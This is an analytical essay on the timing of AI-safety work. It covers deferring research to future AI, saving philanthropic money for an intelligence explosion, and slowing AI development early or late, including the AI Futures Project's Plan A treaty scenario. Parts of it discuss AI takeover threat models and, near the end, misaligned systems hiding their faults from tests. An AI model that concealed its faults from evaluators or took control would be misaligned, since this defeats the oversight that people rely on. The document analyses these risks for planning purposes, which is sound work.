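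The same reader saw a reason to do some work even on questions that could wait. People who have researched a question know what a good answer looks like and can automate the work better, just as it is easier to hire for a job you have done well. The reader also wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, when so much depends on a good handover to AI systems. But doing a lot of that research might produce the training data that the handover needs.

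### How much to discount a question that can probably wait

Ord replied to the post by calculating how much less a question is worth working on now if AI may answer it later. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, before anyone needs the answer, AI does more than 100 times as much work on the question as people could do now, and a 50% chance that it adds almost nothing. Present work keeps about 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1, or about half of what it would otherwise be. If the chance of later AI work is 90%, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.11, a roughly tenfold reduction.

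Ord notes that halving the expected value of work on a topic often isn't enough to change someone's choice, because the value of a person's work varies so much between topics. Suppose a lawyer knows the space treaties, and her work on space would be three times as valuable as anything she could do on the near future of AI companies if nobody else were going to work on either. At a 50% chance that AI will do the space work later, she should still choose space, because its expected value is 1.5 times that of the alternative. She should switch once the chance passes about 67%. Ord concludes that timing should influence the choice of topic but not rule out late topics.

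For a whole field, he assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the work on a question adds the same amount of value. If a question has importance *w* and people have done *x* years of work on it, another year adds value in proportion to *w*/*x*. A field does best when another year would add the same value on every question. If there is a chance *p* that AI will later do the work on a question, the value of another year is multiplied by about 1 − *p*, so the amount of work on it should shrink by the same factor. For example, if a field has 16 researchers and three equally important questions, with 0%, 50% and 90% chances of AI taking them over, it should assign them 10, 5 and 1 researchers. The questions left for later would still each get much more work than a quick first answer takes.

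Ord warned that his result might depend on assuming either no AI help or an overwhelming amount. With logarithmic returns, if AI later does *k* times as much work as people have done, present work keeps 1/(1 + *k*) of its value at the margin. In a middle case where AI does three times as much work, present work would keep a quarter. If there is a 50% chance of 100 times as much, a 30% chance of three times as much and a 20% chance of none, it keeps about 28% of its value. Moderate AI help therefore strengthens the case for waiting, even when nobody expects an overwhelming amount.

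Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but disliked treating it as a discount on a topic's general value. Work done now on a late question is useful mostly in worlds where the AI help fails to come, so he would ask what it could achieve in those worlds. He expected them to look significantly worse, which could give people either more leverage or less. With a 90% chance of later help, the work would be worth about 0.3 instead of 0.11 if it were three times as useful there as Ord's calculation assumes, and about 0.04 if it were a third as useful. Cotton-Barratt didn't know which was closer. He also thought it might be possible to make the help arrive in time, and that this could matter more than any answer produced without it.

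Ord agreed that it is technically correct to condition on worlds where advanced AI advice doesn't arrive in time, but he wasn't sure how much this changes the simpler analysis. A researcher can do this quite easily within a project by working as if no such advice will arrive in time, but it is harder when choosing between projects. Ord also agreed that changing whether AI does the analysis could be important.

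They disagreed more about how high the probability can go. Ord thinks it is hard to be more than 90% confident that AI will do a very large amount of analysis of a key issue before it comes to a head. People outside the companies might not have the tools. AI might improve quickly at engineering and slowly at philosophy. People might also need the analysis earlier than expected, because new ideas take time to spread. Cotton-Barratt thinks that confidence above 90% is often reasonable, because once AI makes a good thing very easy to do, someone will probably do it. He compared this to people before the industrial revolution, who might reasonably have predicted that the world would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

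The disagreement matters more above 90% than below it. A rise from 80% to 90% roughly halves the value of present work, while a rise from 90% to 99% cuts it more than fivefold. Cotton-Barratt's comparison is a good reason to expect the capacity to exist, but it doesn't address Ord's worry that the capacity might belong to people uninterested in the question or arrive after someone has made the decision. Ord's lower limit therefore seems wiser for decisions people might make during a race between companies, and Cotton-Barratt's higher figure seems reasonable for dividing up galaxies. Cotton-Barratt himself would stake only part of the field's effort on the help arriving.

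### What cannot be left to aligned superintelligence

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse answer the objection that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. The sceptic's reasoning is that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so other preparations would be wasted, and an aligned one would solve the remaining problems.

They think the sceptic is often right. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until then. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology and technology for shaping people's preferences until later, although they want at least a few people to become experts in them. But they describe several cases where waiting would be a mistake.

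Some problems may arise before AI can manage them. For example, a group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize complete control of a country or an AI company. Superintelligence would come too late to restore the balance, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI alone, since AI systems could take over more easily with the help of willing people who already had power. People can sometimes postpone a problem. Countries could agree for now not to send probes to settle other solar systems, for instance, which would leave time to ask a superintelligence how to govern settlement.

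Early decisions can set lasting precedents. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027. The previous significant agreement had remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Decisions about who may mine asteroids could influence much larger claims later, even if nobody making those decisions is thinking about the later claims.

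Time lags are another reason to start early, and MacAskill and Moorhouse emphasize those that affect who holds power. Politicians serve terms of several years, company leaders often stay about as long, and replacing either can take months or years. If the intelligence explosion lasts 15 months, most of the people in charge at the end will have been in charge at the start. Voters, investors and employees who want responsible people in those positions have to act before it begins.

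Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, a condition that MacAskill and Moorhouse call a veil of ignorance. For example, the United States and China could each promise that, if it wins the race to superintelligence, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could gain because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it.

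Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a share is its square root. A guaranteed 20% share is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. The favourite gains less, since a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89 and an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.8. But if the favourite has already won everything, keeping its promise would reduce the value of its share from 1 to about 0.89. An early deal is therefore attractive to both sides, but it needs some way to bind the winner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments will be very hard to make.

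People can also prepare now to use AI's help later. Gathering data and writing well-defined questions could make AI useful on a particular problem a few months sooner, which could be valuable when events move fast. In 2025, civil servants in sensitive areas of the US and UK governments could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Governments could also change their purchasing rules and train their staff before they urgently need AI advice.

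The character of AI advisers matters as well as when they become available. An AI adviser could flatter a politician's opinions or encourage her to question them, and companies are already writing specifications for how their systems should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse want these companies to settle difficult cases in advance, such as what an AI system should do if a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. They also want many people to have access to advanced AI advice, except for dangerous parts such as instructions for making bioweapons, because a small group with sole access would be hard to hold to account.

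These tests favour more early work than the just-in-time rule does, partly because they assume help from superintelligence, which would arrive later than the help the rule assumes. Unless the takeoff is very sudden, strategic research capacity will reach 100 times today's level before superintelligence exists. If a problem arises between those two points, superintelligence will come too late to solve it, but earlier AI systems could do much of the thinking. People would mainly need to prepare the means to act on the results in advance, such as treaties, trained staff or stockpiles.

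The rights of digital minds, meaning AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, are a harder case. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work on these rights now is research into which ones would be desirable, and under what conditions. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would leave much of the detail for later unless they expected large numbers of digital minds very soon. A reader of their post agreed that the detailed questions can wait, but argued for working on AI welfare now to keep bad norms from becoming permanent, or to establish good ones that are easy to adopt. That is the strongest reason to start now, and acting on it requires a few simple provisional rules more than a full theory of rights.

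*What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, a post that grew out of a retreat session led by Lizka Vaintrob, suggests another reason not to leave questions for crunch time. There may be some that people should answer for themselves, however well an AI system could answer them. What people owe to digital minds could be one. If so, AI systems could supply arguments and evidence during crunch time, but people would still need time to make up their own minds, and 15 months might not be enough.

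## Whether to save money for the period

Money is easier to store than expertise or trust, and it can grow if invested. A foundation with a billion dollars could pay people to do safety work now, or it could invest the money and buy AI labour when crunch time comes. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 podcast conversation about early-stage research, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for investing it.

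### The case for saving

MacAskill and Davidson think a donor who takes the AI transition seriously should expect very large investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, because the market doesn't seem to have priced in how much AI could change the economy. They also think donors should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion and don't have to spend everything before human-level AI arrives.

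Their main reason is that charities struggle to grow today because they can't hire fast enough. If AI systems could fully replace human researchers, a research group with a bigger budget could buy extra labour almost at once. Cotra has suggested that grants that now pay salaries might then pay for computing power.

AI would also make work that is mostly thinking much cheaper, but large institutions may take years to notice. MacAskill and Davidson expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster. For example, a foundation might fund a careful safety review of every important piece of open-source software for what a handful of reviews cost today.

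They raise several doubts themselves. New donors may crowd out the old ones, and a richer world may offer worse opportunities for giving. Rapid spending can attract grifters or distort a field. A donor's values may also drift during years of saving. The donor could guard against that by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution, but could not then correct the foundation's mistakes.

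MacAskill himself worries that learning to give money away well may require trying something in the real world, seeing what happens and trying again. More AI labour wouldn't shorten those steps. If he is right, a foundation that gave away a few million dollars a year until 2029 couldn't give away billions sensibly in 2030.

They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because a small donor can give everything to the best current opportunity without exhausting it. A donor with billions soon has to move on to worse opportunities.

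### Manifund's reply

According to Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks the figure should be 30–50%, so a donor with $10 billion to give would give $3–5 billion instead of $500 million. The reply first appeared in the newsletter of Manifund, a platform that helps donors fund new projects.

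Carol N first argues that other people's donations will grow faster than any investment. Most future donors who expect powerful AI already own AI shares, so their wealth will rise along with the saver's. Suppose a donor could supply half of all philanthropic funding this year by giving $1 billion. If she waits until her money has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other donors are preparing to give will have grown to $1 trillion, and her share will be 1%.

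This example assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of total spending, so $1 trillion would achieve no more in total than $2 billion does now. That is too pessimistic if crunch time offers more important things to buy. The example also assumes that the new money goes to the same causes as hers, and much of it probably won't. The Next Web reported that Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends.

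The new money may also come late. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion, so giving $100 billion a year would use a quarter of that each year. Fortune (2026) reports that newly rich donors tend to move their shares into a donor-advised fund, which gives them the tax deduction immediately and lets them choose the charities later. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, adds that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion without saying over how many years. Anthropic's employees would have to wait months after a stock market listing to sell their shares.

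*We need unhobbled donors* uses these delays to argue for giving now, since a dollar in 2026 has little competition and can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't. But the delays favour early giving only if the new money arrives before a saver wants to spend hers. If it arrives after crunch time, a donor who saved for crunch time would face little competition then too.

The second argument is about control. MacAskill suggested that a donor might "offload" the running of a foundation to an aligned AI. Carol N replies that waiting until AI is far better and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. AI can already do many tasks, so Carol N would rather spend the money while people still have power. This is a strong objection to handing over a whole foundation, because if anyone could be sure the AI was aligned, alignment would already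 be mostly solved. It is a weaker objection to paying for AI researchers that people monitor, which companies already use. Saved money would therefore be most useful for safety during crunch time, while people can still monitor the AI.

Third, spending now creates later opportunities. MacAskill divides a donor's options into ordinary giving, investing, and spending that will let the donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks the last will often look best. Carol N agrees but thinks ordinary giving has much the same effect. A new organisation needs years to work out what to do, gain trust and establish its legitimacy, and donors need years to learn from grants that failed. A reader added that other slow work has to come first, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories.

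This is the most persuasive part of the reply because it relies on the same slow learning that worries MacAskill. But it doesn't justify every present grant. A five-year grant for routine work that AI will soon do better may not make the organisation any stronger.

Carol N disputes MacAskill's estimate that good present opportunities amount to perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carol N cites the $20 billion that candidates and groups will spend on the 2026 US elections, and proposes giving $100 million to Manifund's own regranting programme and buying Hampshire College. The election figure shows how much money politics can absorb, but not how much good another billion would do. Direct gifts to a campaign are legally limited to $7,000 per donor, according to *We need unhobbled donors*, and most AI safety money comes with tax deductions that restrict its use for lobbying. To influence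 the elections, a rich donor would have to give up the deduction and work mostly through outside groups.

A reader of the reply also quoted a harsher criticism from the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He argues that by the time savers spend their money, people will either have lost or be winning, and if they are winning, funding will be abundant and the best opportunities for influence will have passed. Carol N attributes much of this disagreement to different views of what survival is worth. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, and that the average one is far worse than the best achievable. If he is right, many of the most valuable choices may come during or after the intelligence explosion, when money would still be useful.

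### Whether the returns are realistic

The case for saving also depends on AI investments doing far better than the market. Readers argued about this under *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, a calculation by someone who had put most of a lifetime's likely donations into a donor-advised fund. One commenter thought returns of 50–100% a year would be reasonable, based on recent results from hedge funds that bet on AI. The commenter also reasoned that AI, robotics, chips and their suppliers make up about 3% of the world's capital and will make up most of it after an intelligence explosion, so owning them would return about 30-fold over a decade.

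The second estimate is lower than the first. A 30-fold gain over ten years is about 41% a year, while 50% a year would produce a 58-fold gain. Existing shareholders might also receive less than 30-fold, because companies issue new shares to pay for new factories and data centres. But total capital might grow quickly too, which would raise the figure.

The donor assumed a return of about 5% a year after inflation. Other investors can also see that AI funds have done well, so share prices should already reflect this unless there is reason to think the market is still wrong. The donor added that shares with unusually high returns over three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. A reader of Manifund's newsletter similarly said that anyone who could reliably earn unusually high returns should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street.

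MacAskill and Davidson argue that investors underestimate the intelligence explosion. Someone who shares their forecast can reasonably expect to beat the market, but saving on that basis works only if the forecast is right and the profits come before crunch time.

### Whether money will still buy anything

A donor who saves could earn a hundredfold return and then find nothing worth buying. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) argues that donors to global health should give quickly, because by 2040 there will be nobody left to help if superintelligence goes badly, and nobody will need much help if it goes wonderfully.

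Tristan Cook, who had already modelled the timing of AI safety spending, replied that capital most likely won't be useful. He thinks the most likely result of superintelligence is that people lose power or die out, and he suspects that most good outcomes would look too strange for ordinary wealth to matter much. Another commenter, Caleb Maresca, argued that capital will matter more if AI replaces almost all human labour, because people will no longer be able to earn their way up. Billions of people without savings might need help, and animals might need it even if the transition goes well for humans.

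Jackson Wagner, a third commenter, thought both might be true at different times. He expected a transition during which roughly human-level AI changes the economy quickly while ordinary people can still influence the outcome, after which money would mean little. He thought the transition would be a good time to spend because the most important problems would be clearer, but that everyone else would have noticed them too.

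Saved money would help only if it could buy access to AI systems that could do the work. If the leading company kept its best systems for itself, as Cotra thinks it might, a foundation could buy only weaker ones. The price of computing power might also jump when every company wanted it, since new chip factories take years to build. Investing the savings in AI shares would offset part of that rise, because the same demand would make companies that own chips more valuable.

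### A break-even calculation

Suppose invested money grows tenfold by crunch time and there is a 40% chance that the donor can use it then. A saved dollar becomes 10 × 0.4 = 4 usable dollars on average. Waiting is therefore better than giving now only if a dollar today does less than four times as much good as a dollar spent in crunch time. The table gives the break-even ratio for other assumptions.

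| Growth by crunch time | 10% chance of use | 40% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28-fold (5% a year for five years) | 0.13 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| 7.6-fold (50% a year for five years) | 0.76 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 10-fold | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 30-fold | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 40 | 80 |

At ordinary market returns, saving makes sense only if a dollar does more good in crunch time than now, almost regardless of the chance of using the money. At a hundredfold return, saving can be the better choice even if that chance is only 10%.

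Other donors' funding affects how much good a dollar saved for crunch time does. Suppose the good a dollar does falls in proportion to total funding, as in Carol N's example. If funding for the same causes grows tenfold, a dollar in crunch time does a tenth as much good as one today. Given the tenfold return and the 40% chance, waiting is then justified only if the work available in crunch time is at least 2.5 times as important as the work available now. That threshold rises to 12.5 times if funding grows 50-fold, and to 125 times if it grows 500-fold, from $2 billion to $1 trillion, based on Carol N's figures.

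Multiplying the average return by the average chance of use can also overstate the value of saving, because money may soon stop mattering in the worlds where AI shares soar. Suppose a boom and a slower transition are equally likely. In the boom, savings grow 18-fold but have only a 20% chance of being usable. In the slower transition, they double and have a 60% chance of being usable. The average return is still tenfold and the average chance of use 40%, but a saved dollar now becomes an average of 0.5 × (18 × 0.2) + 0.5 × (2 × 0.6) = 2.4 usable dollars, so the break-even ratio falls from 4 to 2.4.

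The ratio applies to each grant separately. A large donor should fund every present opportunity that does more than four times as much good per dollar as crunch-time spending would, then save the rest of the money. A small donor who can find one such grant has no reason to save. Much of the gap between 5% and 30–50% comes from disagreement about how many present grants would meet this threshold.

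### An older model of how fast to spend

In 2022 Cook and Guillaume Corlouer worked out a whole spending schedule. They imagined one funder who controls all the money for AI risk and who each year chooses how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to invest. With their central assumptions, money *M*, the stock of research *R* and the stock of influence *I* change as follows, where *x* is spending on each:

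- Money: d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x*_R − *x*_I
- Research: d*R*/d*t* = *x*_R^0.3 − 0.03*R*
- Influence: d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *x*_I^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

The return *r* starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Old research loses about 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years. The factor *c* falls as more groups compete to influence AI, until influence costs 50 times as much as it did in 2015. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. An S-shaped curve turns preparedness into a probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. The funder maximises that probability averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI, discounted by 2% a year for other catastrophes.

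Cook and Corlouer started with $4 billion and estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk. The best spending schedules were much faster. These are the approximate average rates for 2022 to 2030, in per cent of capital per year.

| Median date for AGI | Success is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 2040 | 18 | 12 | 6–8 |
| 2050 | 15 | 10 | 5–9 |

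The best spending schedule raised the objective by 2% to 39%, depending on the case, compared with spending a steady 4% a year. When success is hard and AGI is far off, the funder does better to save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

Several of the model's assumptions favoured spending early. Influence got more expensive as competitors arrived, AGI might come while much of the money was still invested, and in the main results any money left then was worth nothing. Steeply diminishing returns favoured spending more slowly. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times as much money buys only twice as much research in a year, and the best rate of spending rose when Cook and Corlouer assumed that returns diminished less steeply. They also suggested that, if influence is important and getting more expensive, crunch time might already have passed.

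They also added a "fire alarm", a short warning that AGI is about to arrive. If funders could spend a tenth of their money in the six months after the alarm, the objective rose by 36%. Unexpectedly, the alarm also made it better to spend faster beforehand. This result somewhat supports MacAskill's view that the best early spending prepares a donor to spend well later.

The timelines in the model are now four years old. Cook and Corlouer's short case, a median of 2030, is now close to Cotra's forecast of the early 2030s. Newer timelines therefore favour the top row, where three years of spending at 25–35% would use up between 58% and 73% of the money if it earned nothing. More money also favours faster spending, since in the model a richer funder spends a larger share. The original estimate of the effective altruism community's wealth was $32.3 billion, more than half of which belonged to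 Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. The $400 billion that may now be available is over ten times as much, though no single funder controls it.

Higher investment returns and AI labour both strengthen the case for saving. Tenfold growth in five years is 58% a year, nearly three times the model's starting rate. AI labour might raise the exponent on research spending in the last months before AGI. With an exponent of 0.9, ten times the money would buy almost eight times as much research. Cook and Corlouer assumed an exponent of 0.05 for those months, so ten times the money would buy only 12% more. They suggested that anyone who expected a slow takeoff with highly capable AI tools should assume high returns to research spending in that period.

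In a second version of the model, funders build up skills, trust and money, then convert them into work that soon goes out of date. Heavy spending begins only after the most likely date for AGI. One commenter objected to this timing and wondered whether so counterintuitive a result was a reason to reject the model. Waiting past that date makes sense in the model as long as capacity grows faster than the yearly chance of AGI falls. For example, if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in its most likely year and a 4.5% chance in the next, while a funder's capacity grows by 20%, then the chance of AGI multiplied by capacity rises from 0.05 to 1.2 × 0.045 = 0.054.

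Still, a funder who followed this schedule would reach the most likely year with most of its capacity unspent. Saving that much looks attractive because capacity is assumed to grow 40% a year at first, falling to 20%, but nobody can be sure that skills and trust will grow that fast. Another commenter, who had modelled donors' timing as a game between funders, found that the value of spending after the alarm depended on whether the model counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such spending. The error therefore matters most to anyone using the model to plan for crunch time.

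*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* uses a much simpler model. If AGI were equally likely to come in five years or ten, a donor would spread half the money evenly over five years and the other half over ten. That makes 15% of the original sum each year for the first five years and 5% for the next five. For a range of possible dates with a median of seven years, the first year's gift is about 20%. The model leaves out investment returns and assumes that money is useless after AGI, and MacAskill and Davidson disagree with most early givers on both points.

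### Donors who own AI shares

Many of the donors with the most to save got rich from AI companies. *We need unhobbled donors* describes the largest pools of recent wealth as "mostly implicated in the problem they would be funding to address". It predicts that the OpenAI Foundation will avoid work that would materially affect OpenAI's position, because the two have similar boards. METR can't accept the foundation's money without losing its independence. Coefficient Giving has also faced suspicion, and its head, Alexander Berger, has denied that it is "the Anthropic Foundation".

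Saving would give other funders the same conflict of interest. A foundation that held AI shares until crunch time would have its largest budget if companies had raced ahead, and it would lose money by supporting rules that slowed them down. Mowshowitz adds that investing in AI speeds up the problem. The effect is clearest when a foundation buys new shares, because the company spends the proceeds. Buying existing NVIDIA shares from another investor gives NVIDIA no money directly and has at most a small effect on how cheaply it can raise money.

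People who urge donors to give now also have interests. Manifund's reply recommends Manifund's own programme, and the essay comes from someone who works in the field that would receive the money. Donors could reduce their own conflict of interest by selling AI shares, but in the break-even table the lower return can be enough on its own to make giving now the better choice. *We need unhobbled donors* suggests two ways to give early without selling. Anthropic employees could borrow against their future donations, or one donor could fund AI safety now in return for another's promise to fund a different cause later.

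## Whether to slow AI development early or late

A company that is ahead of its rivals can slow down and work on safety until its nearest rival catches up. It can use up its lead only once, so it has to choose between slowing down now and saving the lead for crunch time. A government's choice is different, because a law slows every company it covers, and passing one this year doesn't prevent a stricter one later.

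### What extra time is good for

Stein-Perlman listed what people could do with more time before dangerous AI arrives. Researchers could learn more about safety and strategy, governments could pass laws, and the field could recruit more people. Companies could do the extra work needed to make a dangerous system safe, known as the safety tax. Developers and officials might also understand the situation better and act on their beliefs.

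A large part of the case for saving a slowdown until late in AI development is that nobody can spend money on making a system safe before it exists. Recruiting, by contrast, works at least as well in the quieter early years as during crunch time.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave similar advice in 2023. In a conference talk, he described how a company might align transformative AI with roughly the methods then available. He thought there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover if companies deployed such systems within ten years under a plan like his. One of his two main suggestions for lowering the risk was to "go slower at the end". He thought much of the danger comes from giving a system important work before anyone has had time to understand it, and he would feel substantially safer if companies automated research over a decade instead of in one year.

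Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the matching argument against slowing too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or significantly deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He finds current models far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. Anthropic stood to lose from a pause in 2023, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether one made sense.

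### Spending a lead

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops improving its models today and moves everyone to safety, it gets six months of safety research before the rival catches up. If it waits until AI makes research five times as fast, the same six months give it the equivalent of 30 months of research at today's speed.

But the lead may shrink before then, because staff change employers, rivals train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, and spies steal secrets. If the lead falls to four months, slowing down late would produce 20 months' worth of research.

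The rival will also have AI help. If it is four months behind at today's research speed and its research runs at twice that speed, it closes the gap in two months. The leader, whose research runs at five times today's speed, gets ten months' worth of safety research in that time. If the rival's research also runs at five times today's speed, it catches up in about 24 days and the leader gets only four months' worth, less than if it had slowed down at the start. In general, the amount of safety research the leader gets by slowing late is the size of the gap multiplied by the ratio of its research speed to the rival's, so waiting is better only if the leader has much better AI help.

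Some safety research also makes AI more capable. If a fifth of the work only makes AI more capable, the ten months fall to eight and the early figure falls from 6 to 4.8.

Finally, the company might miss the moment, either because nobody recognises it or because its leaders refuse to stop when a rival is close. If the chance of this is 50%, slowing late produces four months' worth on average.

| Assumption added at each step | Slowing now (months' worth of safety research) | Slowing late |
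|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead, and research runs five times as fast later | 6 | 30 |
| The lead shrinks to four months | 6 | 20 |
| The rival's research runs at twice today's speed | 6 | 10 |
| A fifth of the work only makes AI more capable | 4.8 | 8 |
| There is a 50% chance of missing the moment | 4.8 | 4 |

Under the first four assumptions, waiting is better only if the company has more than a 60% chance of acting at the right moment. The table counts every month of research as equally useful, which probably undervalues the late months. If research on nearly critical systems taught people twice as much per month, slowing late would beat slowing early by 8 to 4.8 even at a 50% chance.

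Six months is a generous lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading US developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that they usually lead Chinese models by no more than 6–12 months.

A company can use up its lead gradually. In Cotra's view, a pause can be partial, measured by the share of AI labour that a company takes off capability work. A company with much better AI help than its rival could slow down this way without falling behind. If its research could run at five times today's speed and its rival's at twice, it could move up to 60% of its labour to safety and still progress as fast as the rival, assuming that progress is proportional to labour. If both could run at five times today's speed, any such transfer would reduce its lead unless the two companies slowed down together.

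### Restrictions that build on one another

Stein-Perlman thought buying time now mostly doesn't use up the chance to buy time later. A policy that slows dangerous AI makes similar policies more likely, because officials gain experience and the public gets used to them. He saw two exceptions. A company can't use the same lead twice, and campaigners have to divide their effort between slowing AI now and preparing to slow it later.

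He also warned that a badly designed early restriction could use up the leading companies' advantage. For example, a temporary ban on training runs larger than 10^25 arithmetic operations would stop only those companies and let the others catch up. Raising the price of computing power would slow everyone by roughly the same amount, and restricting the spread of ideas would mostly slow the companies behind.

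A simpler reason for governments to start early is that they are slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. For the same reason, researchers who want a halt lasting decades have drafted a treaty that builds up in stages from today's arrangements.

In August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about pacing AI development, the AI Futures Project published options for the US government. In its post *How to pace the US frontier*, the group says slowing down matters most late in an intelligence explosion, because moving too fast is riskier then and smarter AI systems make each extra month more valuable. But it also thinks the government could start today with almost no preparation, and would begin with simple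 rules before trying better ones that are harder to run.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A second option would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies have to publish. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but the publication rule would discourage companies from doing capability research under the safety label, because publishing it would help their competitors. The safety share would start at about 5% and rise as auditors learned what worked. A third option would bar companies from using an AI model in their research until at least nine months after it finished training.

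These rules slow progress at different times. In the hypothetical 15-month window, research speed doubles with each year's worth of progress. Suppose one rule halves research speed throughout the window, while another ties it to the best model that is at least nine months old. Suppose also that research using models from before the window runs at today's speed. The two rules then have these effects, in months:

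| Rule | Length of the window | Time for the next three years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2 |
| Research runs at half speed | 30 | 4 |
| Only models at least nine months old can help | 25 | 8 |

Halving research speed adds 15 months to the window but only 2 months to the dangerous period after it. The age rule adds 10 months to the window and 6 to the dangerous period. A government can therefore pass a rule early and have its main effect come later, without having to guess when crunch time will start.

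Weak security is a reason to prefer a rule that slows development more early on. If rivals can steal or copy the best models, a leader that stays longer at lower levels of capability gives them less to take. The AI Futures Project thinks a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models.

A slowdown by one country can remove only part of the risk. In the group's purely illustrative numbers, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and careful US regulation that still kept the country ahead of China would reduce it to about 40%. The group wants an international agreement because of the remaining risk.

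### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario for how it thinks such an agreement ought to happen (summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to control the supply of new AI chips, declare where existing ones are and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

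From the early 2030s, both countries gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment in heavily guarded data centres. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, compared with about 2030 in the group's default scenario. The longest stop comes late, as Shlegeris advised, but it depends on a deal and an inspection system that governments set up years earlier.

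In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that under Plan A governments should gain time, make companies publish nearly all their AI research, and let other companies and countries catch up. Plan A therefore gives up the lead that a company acting alone would need in order to slow down. A lead matters much less once inspectors can check that nobody is racing, and Kokotajlo would rather avoid a world in which a few companies or one president control all the best systems.

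He also wants the slowdown to be reversible. Computing power would keep growing during a pause, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart even faster, with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much of it. This is a serious objection to any early pause that leaves chip production alone. Plan A proposes that the parties would destroy the data centres they had built since the deal, returning everyone to roughly where they started. It is hard to imagine a government destroying its most valuable infrastructure during a crisis, when it would trust its rival least.

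Kokotajlo doesn't think a few months would be enough to solve alignment. Misaligned systems might hide their faults until it is too late, so developers can't rely on quick tests, and he expects that they will have to stop and restart training several times. He puts more hope in a large population of aligned, human-level AI researchers working for a few years. If he is right, a six-month lead is too short even in the best case, where it yields 30 months' worth of research.

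The group also sees dangers in going too slowly. Arms agreements break down. START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted decades before they lapsed, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might set off its own intelligence explosion after a little over a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, people may eventually be able to train dangerous systems on university equipment, which no inspector could track.

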